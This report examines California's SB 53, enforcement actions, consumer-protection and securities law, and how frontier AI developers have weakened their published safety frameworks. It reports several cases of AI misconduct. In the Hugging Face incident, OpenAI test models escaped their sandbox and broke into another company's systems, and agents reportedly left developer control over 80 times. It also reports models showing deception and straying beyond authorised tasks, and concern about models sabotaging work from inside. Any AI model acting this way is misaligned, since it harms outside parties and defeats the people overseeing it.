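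These figures are maximums, and a court would set lower penalties for minor violations. Even the maximums are small compared with the cost of a delay. If holding back a model for a week cost a company of Anthropic's size only 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $13 million, roughly twice the maximum for six violations. A higher limit would change that comparison but would not help anyone find a hidden amendment. A public finding that a company had broken its safety rules could also hurt it with customers and investors, which may well be the more serious threat for the largest developers.

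### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under section 22757.15 or issued guidance on how developers may change their frameworks. SB 53 gives his office no power to fill the gaps with regulations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules about which developers it covered, but legislators removed even that limited power. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California makes as it begins to apply the law.

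There may be investigations that the public doesn't know about. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model. OpenAI denied this. Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. In September he said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

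His largest known case against a frontier developer concerns an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to notify the state, because SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The one other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED concluded that this exclusion applied to OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California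 to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen the law.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

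The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. But two of the allegations resemble grounds in section 22757.15. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled the public about how securely it tested its models. To bring the same allegations under SB 53, he would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's framework and that the statements concerned either catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework. He also wants a court order changing how OpenAI conducts its tests, a remedy that section 22757.15 does not provide. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the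 company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The dispute over documents bears on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, even though it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this account is right, a subpoena alone may not produce the board papers or draft amendments he would need to prove that a justification was false. A lawsuit would give him stronger means of obtaining documents, but he needs enough information to file one. A secret change to a framework may have no witnesses outside the company, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which an outside victim noticed.

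Employees are the most likely source for such a case, but SB 53 protects only those whose work concerns critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes the late amendments that led to this limit. A communications employee who helped write a false justification would probably not qualify. However, SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and other employees can report violations of SB 53 under that law.

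Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for internal reports, and every quarter they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors who are not accused in them. This could give the Attorney General useful written evidence of what a company's leaders knew. If a safety employee reported in April that the company had stopped following its framework, and the company published a statement in August that it was complying, the directors would find it hard to claim they had not known about the problem.

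From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the reports that protected employees have made to his office. The public may therefore learn that employees have reported violations without learning which developers they work for.

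## Do consumer protection and securities laws stop a company from going back on published promises?

Long before SB 53, American regulators dealt with companies that rewrote their public promises, mostly about privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, takes the position that a company may change its privacy policy for future data, but generally needs people's consent to apply the new policy to data it collected from them under the old one. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so an enforcer or a private plaintiff could try to extend this rule to frontier AI frameworks.

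### The FTC's cases on changed promises

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A company can therefore act unfairly even when it is open about what it is doing.

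The FTC settled its first case about a changed privacy policy in 2004, as Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) recounts. Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and about two months later it rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC charged that the rentals made the original promise false, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had already provided. It also charged that Gateway had broken a promise to notify customers of material changes. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply future changes to existing data unless customers opted in.

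Facebook's case involved far more people. In December 2009 the company made public some information that users had been able to restrict, such as their lists of friends. The FTC alleged that overriding users' earlier choices this way was both deceptive and unfair. The final order, in 2012, required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their non-public information more widely than their settings allowed, and to undergo outside privacy assessments for 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of the 2012 order.

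In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI training, warning that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for this purpose and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The warning was a staff post, which doesn't bind courts, and it concerned only data. But the quoted phrase describes two separate faults, secrecy and retroactivity. A company can fix the first by announcing the change, but it needs consent to fix the second. SB 53's amendment clause addresses only secrecy.

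### How far the analogy goes

Gateway's customers had given it valuable data in reliance on a promise and couldn't take it back. The FTC could identify the people affected, and Gateway could have asked each of them for permission. A developer that publishes a safety framework, by contrast, tells the whole public how it will behave. Most of the people its safeguards protect have given it nothing in exchange, and many will never use its products. If the developer stops testing future models for weapons risk, it isn't misusing data that people gave it, and it has no list of people to ask for consent.

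A deception case needs a consumer whom the company was likely to mislead, such as a bank that chose a model because the developer promised outside testing. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never heard of the framework, although the FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material. The developer would also reply that its framework openly provides for updates, so no reasonable reader would expect the commitments to be permanent. In an unrelated private suit about usage limits on its subscriptions, Anthropic argued that its clear written terms would not have misled a reasonable consumer, as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The developer's defence is weaker against a retroactive change, because Gateway had also told customers that its policy might change and the FTC still brought a case against it.

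An unfairness claim looks more promising for bystanders, who can't avoid a risk from a model that somebody else uses. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial injury. But the agency would have to show that dropping the safeguard created such a risk, and weigh that risk against the benefits of an earlier release. It would have to argue about how dangerous the model is, a question that SB 53 largely leaves to developers. It would also have to persuade a court that the victim of an attack planned with a chatbot was injured as a consumer.

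The analogy works best for a model that customers already use. Suppose a hospital group buys access to a model whose developer promises to monitor it for misuse and to keep its weights in a high-security environment for as long as it is on sale. The hospitals build their software around the model and send it patient records. If the developer then drops the extra security for that model, the hospitals have already acted on the old terms and would find it expensive to leave, which puts them in much the same position as Gateway's customers. FTC staff made a similar point in 2024, that switching between digital services can be hard.

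Changing the pass mark after a test is also retroactive in the ordinary sense. For example, an outside laboratory might find that an unreleased model crosses a danger threshold, and the developer might then raise the threshold and release the model. This could be more dangerous than the change in the hospital example, but the consumer protection case is weaker because no customer had relied on the old threshold when buying the model. The case is stronger if the developer advertises that the model passed its safety tests without disclosing that it changed the pass mark after seeing the result.

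The privacy cases offer little help if the developer applies a weaker rule only to models it has not yet trained, because those cases allow a company to change its policy for the future with proper notice.

Customer consent would be a poor safeguard even for a model already in use. Gateway's customers were deciding about their own information, whereas checks against biological weapons mainly protect people other than the customer. A company that buys access to a model might therefore agree to weaker checks in exchange for a faster or cheaper service. For catastrophic risks, it would make more sense to keep the old safeguards in force for models already tested or sold under them.

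### Consumer protection cases over AI safety

Enforcers have begun to treat developers' safety assurances as statements to consumers. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted material on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

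Eight states sued OpenAI the same day. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Texas followed with a suit under its deceptive trade practices laws. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and a requirement that a court-appointed expert approve new models (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026). That approval requirement would go much further than anything the California Attorney General can obtain under SB 53.

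Florida's suit, filed in June, comes closer to a dispute about a safety procedure. The state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In September the state filed a motion to stop OpenAI from building further models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the motion was still pending in November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

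These suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users and allegedly false assurances, and none appears to be based on a change to a published framework. But they show that a state can seek strong remedies for a misleading safety claim without an AI-specific law.

### Can a California plaintiff borrow SB 53?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a violation of almost any other law. The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs who lost money or property because of the practice can seek an injunction or the return of their money, but not penalties.

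The penalty could exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. At $2,500 per violation, a statement sent to 400 people could bring a $1 million penalty, and the largest developers have many millions of customers.

Only the Attorney General can recover civil penalties under SB 53. A developer would argue that this shows legislators chose a single enforcer, and that a private plaintiff who can't sue under SB 53 shouldn't be able to bring the same case under another law. The developer could contrast SB 53 with AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the UCL.

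The plaintiff seems to have the better argument. In its 1999 *Cel-Tech* decision, the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks a UCL suit only if it bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. In 2013 the same court let bank customers base a UCL suit on a federal law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it directly. California's legislators can prevent this kind of borrowing, as they did in the state's main consumer privacy act, which says its provisions can't be the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence. The developer could still reply that SB 53 preserves only *existing* remedies, and that no one could sue over a broken frontier AI framework before SB 53 created the duty to follow one. No court appears to have decided the question.

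Borrowing from consumer protection and securities laws would help most when a developer breaks its framework or hides a change. A court could then order the developer to comply instead of only imposing a penalty. But unless the order required the developer to keep its old commitments, it could lawfully weaken its framework and comply with the new version.

If the developer weakens its framework openly and follows SB 53's procedure, a plaintiff has no violation of the statute on which to base a claim. The plaintiff could still call the change "unfair", but the developer would answer that the statute's amendment clause clearly permits it. That answer is plausible, though the clause only sets out what a developer must do after a modification and doesn't expressly approve every modification. This defense wouldn't work against a claim that the developer misled the public, since nothing in SB 53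 permits deception.

Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows how the state can use the UCL without relying on SB 53. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. He can rely on blog posts and other public statements whether or not OpenAI included them in its framework.

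### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

Their case is about the activity itself rather than broken promises. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful:

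- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Its many quotations from the companies' leaders include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If the plaintiffs won, a developer could have to stop even if it followed its published framework perfectly.

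The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of the companies' models. This is a serious argument in California, where the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the UCL if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit. The requested halt to new models is probably harder to win. A judge who accepted that some cyberattacks were unlawful could order better containment instead, and the companies would presumably argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

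No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny described the suit on 13 November, and none appears to have done so by early December.

### When a change misleads investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can now sue over what it tells them about safety, mainly under two federal rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document a company files before it offers shares. The company can be liable for a material falsehood or misleading omission in it even if nobody intended to deceive. Rule 10b-5 also covers other statements, including those on a company's website, but an investor has to prove intent or serious recklessness. Under both, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

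Suppose a company tells investors that an outside laboratory tests every model before release. The statement is false if the company has already stopped the testing. If the company stops six months later, courts disagree about whether and when it has to update a statement that was true when made but that later events have made untrue. A warning that "we may revise our safety policy" makes it harder for investors to challenge a later revision, but it could mislead them if the board had already approved that revision. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a comparable claim to proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had presented a privacy failure as a future risk after Google had discovered one.

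Vague language protects companies here too. In 2017 the same court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, partly because it considered the code aspirational. A court would probably treat a framework that says a developer "may consider" outside tests the same way, but not a specific claim about tests the developer has already run. The law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts and plans, but not for those made in connection with an initial public offering.

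In its amended registration statement of 10 November, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite, a passage that the nonprofits quoted against it two days later. It also told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Raising that threshold later would not make the November statement false. An investor would have a stronger claim if Anthropic had already decided on the change when it filed the statement but did not disclose it, or if it later claimed to be applying the same standard.

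Even then, investors would generally need to have lost money. Under Rule 10b-5, they have to show that the deception caused the loss, typically by showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. Someone whose shares are still worth more than the offering price has nothing to recover under section 11. This makes securities law an unreliable way to protect the public, because shareholders may benefit when a company drops an expensive safeguard and releases its model sooner.

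## What have developers changed in their published frameworks?

Developers amended their frameworks well before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late. That October it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month interval led to rushed tests. Anthropic disclosed the late round on its policy updates page, along with three other cases where it had not fully followed the policy's wording.

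This change would have satisfied SB 53's amendment rule, because Anthropic published the new text and a reason for it. The late tests would still have violated the old text. SB 53 doesn't apply to changes made before 2026, but most of them would have satisfied the rule for the same reason, including some that drew heavy criticism.

### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework it had introduced in December 2023. Under the old version, it assessed models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that could help someone swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

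A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to measure before release and much vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Both may be right, but OpenAI replaced a test it had to run with terms of service that bind its customers. A developer could leave persuasion out of an SB 53 framework, since it isn't part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

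The update also allowed OpenAI to release a "high-risk" model with sufficient safeguards, whereas the 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Part of that difference is in the labels, because the 2023 version rated models after taking their safeguards into account.

A new clause about competitors was more significant. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend partly on its least careful competitor. It could also make it unclear when SB 53's amendment rule applies, because a developer that lowers a requirement under such a clause can argue that it is applying its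 framework, not modifying it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a less prominent change. The new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was happy overall that the company had updated the document. OpenAI hadn't concealed the change, since anyone could find it by comparing the two versions, but it is less clear that the company justified it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a dozen edits at once could argue that one general explanation covers them all.

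Goldman and Kahn report that several experts did praise the update's clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that might copy themselves or get around safeguards.

### Anthropic narrows its security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote in its ASL-3 security standard. The standard covers which thieves the company must be able to keep from stealing a model's weights. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called this "a minor revision" on its updates page and linked to a marked-up copy.

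The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. ASL-3 protections are mainly for models that could help large numbers of amateurs make weapons. Anthropic thought amateurs were more likely to get that help through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from a stolen copy of the model. The protections also apply to models that can do a junior AI researcher's work. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about the model sabotaging work from the inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

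The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic counted any insider with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated, and he thought such insiders could make up a large share of its technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop them either. He also rejected the reasoning about AI research, because a less careful developer that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own work.

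Anthropic might also have been out of compliance until it changed the text, because a company that already met the old standard would have little obvious reason to lower it days before a release. Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary security measures that cost too much to keep up. He also credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes, and considered most other companies' safety policies worse.

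Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that people had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it required making even technical employees with authorised access unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If they were right, Anthropic probably needed the amendment to comply. But others had always read the standard more loosely, so his account doesn't prove a breach.

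One person replied to Greenblatt that a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer, and may honestly conclude that its original standard was too strict. On this view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly as a statement of the company's current thinking, and people shouldn't treat it as a binding promise. Greenblatt answered that companies publish policies in advance partly so that outsiders can object, and a last-minute change leaves them no time to. The other person partly agreed and suggested a public comment period before changes take effect. SB 53 doesn't require one. Anthropic published its new footnote, with a reason, on the day it took effect, which would easily have satisfied the law.

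### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding safeguards are only recommendations, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

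Anthropic (2026) explained the decision in a public announcement. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower, more careful studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that its policy envisaged for future models. According to a report Anthropic cited by the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

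Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and was speaking for himself, was more enthusiastic about it than either. He had pushed for the change for about a year and considered the old commitment a design flaw. He saw no realistic way to protect models from state hackers within two years except by slowing development drastically, possibly for years. If Anthropic slowed down alone, he expected rivals to take advantage and the public to see the company as alarmist because it couldn't yet prove the danger. He also thought unreachable goals motivated staff less than difficult but achievable ones.

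Karnofsky argued that if a company must stop work once it declares a model dangerous, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model is safe. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected more candid risk assessments once a bad result no longer triggered a pause.

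This is a real problem, but the argument applies to almost any safety rule with consequences, because the consequences give a company a reason to misreport what triggers them. One solution is to remove the consequences, and another is to have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic also partly adopted the second by promising outside review of some of its risk assessments.

Gallagher drew the opposite lesson, that the requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. She recalled Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". GovAI thought it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

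### Was it ever a promise?

Some of the disagreement is about how firm the old commitment was. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. He blamed the company for giving people the impression that its commitment was binding. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an earlier critique, had argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that the company presented it misleadingly.

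Anthropic itself has described the policy in firmer terms. When it loosened parts of the policy in October 2024, it wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.4, it wrote that the previous policy "committed" the company to reducing risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. So it seems fair to call this a commitment, though Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw it.

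A narrower commitment survives. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
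- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is careful and another is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken either promise.

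SB 53's amendment rule presumably didn't apply to this voluntary policy, but the February rewrite would have met it anyway. The policy is stricter than the statute in one respect, because Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which rules out a release under an unpublished version. The board must also approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body supposed to hold the company to its public mission. California presumably can't enforce either of these steps.

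### What Anthropic added, and what it trimmed later

Version 3.0 also created new duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve it. An outside expert must review any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model.

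The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it describes as non-binding. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't reach it. This is a weak limit on the direction of changes, but SB 53 sets no such limit. Some of the goals have produced results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

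Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts part of a Risk Report. It also narrowed guaranteed staff access to unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

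Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. The February text could be read as covering either a doubling of researchers' productivity or a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it had meant the second, which is harder to reach. It wrote on its updates page that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". In July the company added that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

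Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so it didn't use the narrower wording to avoid that conclusion, even though both revisions look convenient for a company approaching the threshold.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update tightened some of its security provisions. xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. According to Gallagher, its fuller August version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. This promise was unusually precise, but xAI soon disputed which models it covered.

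The broadest evidence of weakening is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each "weakened or eliminated" a promise to stop development when a model approached a preset danger level. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

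Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a good reason to treat the grades with caution. The finding about pause commitments depends less on opinion, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. But "weakened or eliminated" could cover a wide range of changes, and Axios didn't report what wording Google DeepMind or Meta changed. Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, even though it had openly withdrawn the best-known of these commitments five months earlier.

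As of early December 2026, the latest versions appear to be Anthropic's voluntary policy of 8 July, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 of April and xAI's framework of 30 June.

### Holding models back without a promise

Companies have also stopped releases after loosening their frameworks. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in *Managing frontier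 AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

This was an expensive decision for OpenAI, which competes closely with Anthropic and Google, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always put launch dates ahead of safety standards. Outsiders can infer less from it about whether the framework itself constrains OpenAI, because "company standards" could mean a commitment in the framework or an internal rule that OpenAI can change without publishing anything.

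Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its commitment to do something similar. The pause fits Karnofsky's argument fairly well, because he had always said that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances and objected only to promising one in advance.

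The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to those that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A voluntary pause may protect the public as well as a promised one while it lasts. But the public can't plan on it continuing, and an enforcer has no written commitment to cite if the company ends it early.

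### How many of the weakenings were quiet?

The table lists ten changes that reduced what a developer had promised. "Played down" means that the company published the new text but described the change as minor, left it out of a prominent summary, or drew a credible complaint that it had said too little about it. The last column shows whether each change would have satisfied SB 53's amendment rule if the rule had applied.

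| Date | Developer | What became weaker | How the developer announced it | SB 53's rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three | Openly | Yes |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Played down | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No persuasion tests before release | Openly | Yes |
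| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | Openly | Probably |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No required tests of fine-tuned models | Played down | Doubtful |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes more insiders | Played down | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general commitment to pause | Openly | Yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Played down | Yes |
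| July 2026 | Anthropic | Same threshold narrowed again | Openly | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted reports | Openly | Yes |

Anthropic's March 2025 update shows how a company can publish a change and still leave most readers unaware of it. The company had promised to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It replaced this with a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its updates page described the new version as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise, but only the changelog explained that this promise replaced the older one, which the company now considered needlessly complex.

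The companies disclosed six of the ten weakenings openly and played down four. None was a fully hidden change to the text, but the table couldn't include a change that nobody outside the company knew about. Seven of the ten rows are Anthropic's, largely because it keeps the most detailed public record of its changes, so the count is weak evidence of which company has weakened its framework most.

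The May 2025 footnote is the hardest change to classify. Anthropic published the change and a reason for it, so it counts as a quiet weakening only if the company actually made it because it couldn't meet the old standard in time. An enforcer would need Anthropic's internal security assessments from that month to find out.

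## How can commitments weaken without an amendment?

Developers sometimes do less than their frameworks appear to promise without changing the text. SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes doesn't apply in these cases, because the developer hasn't modified its framework. Most of the known disputes of this kind in 2026 began with complaints from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares AI companies' conduct with their safety policies. The group wants stricter rules for these companies, so its complaints need checking against the documents.

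### OpenAI reads a condition into its framework

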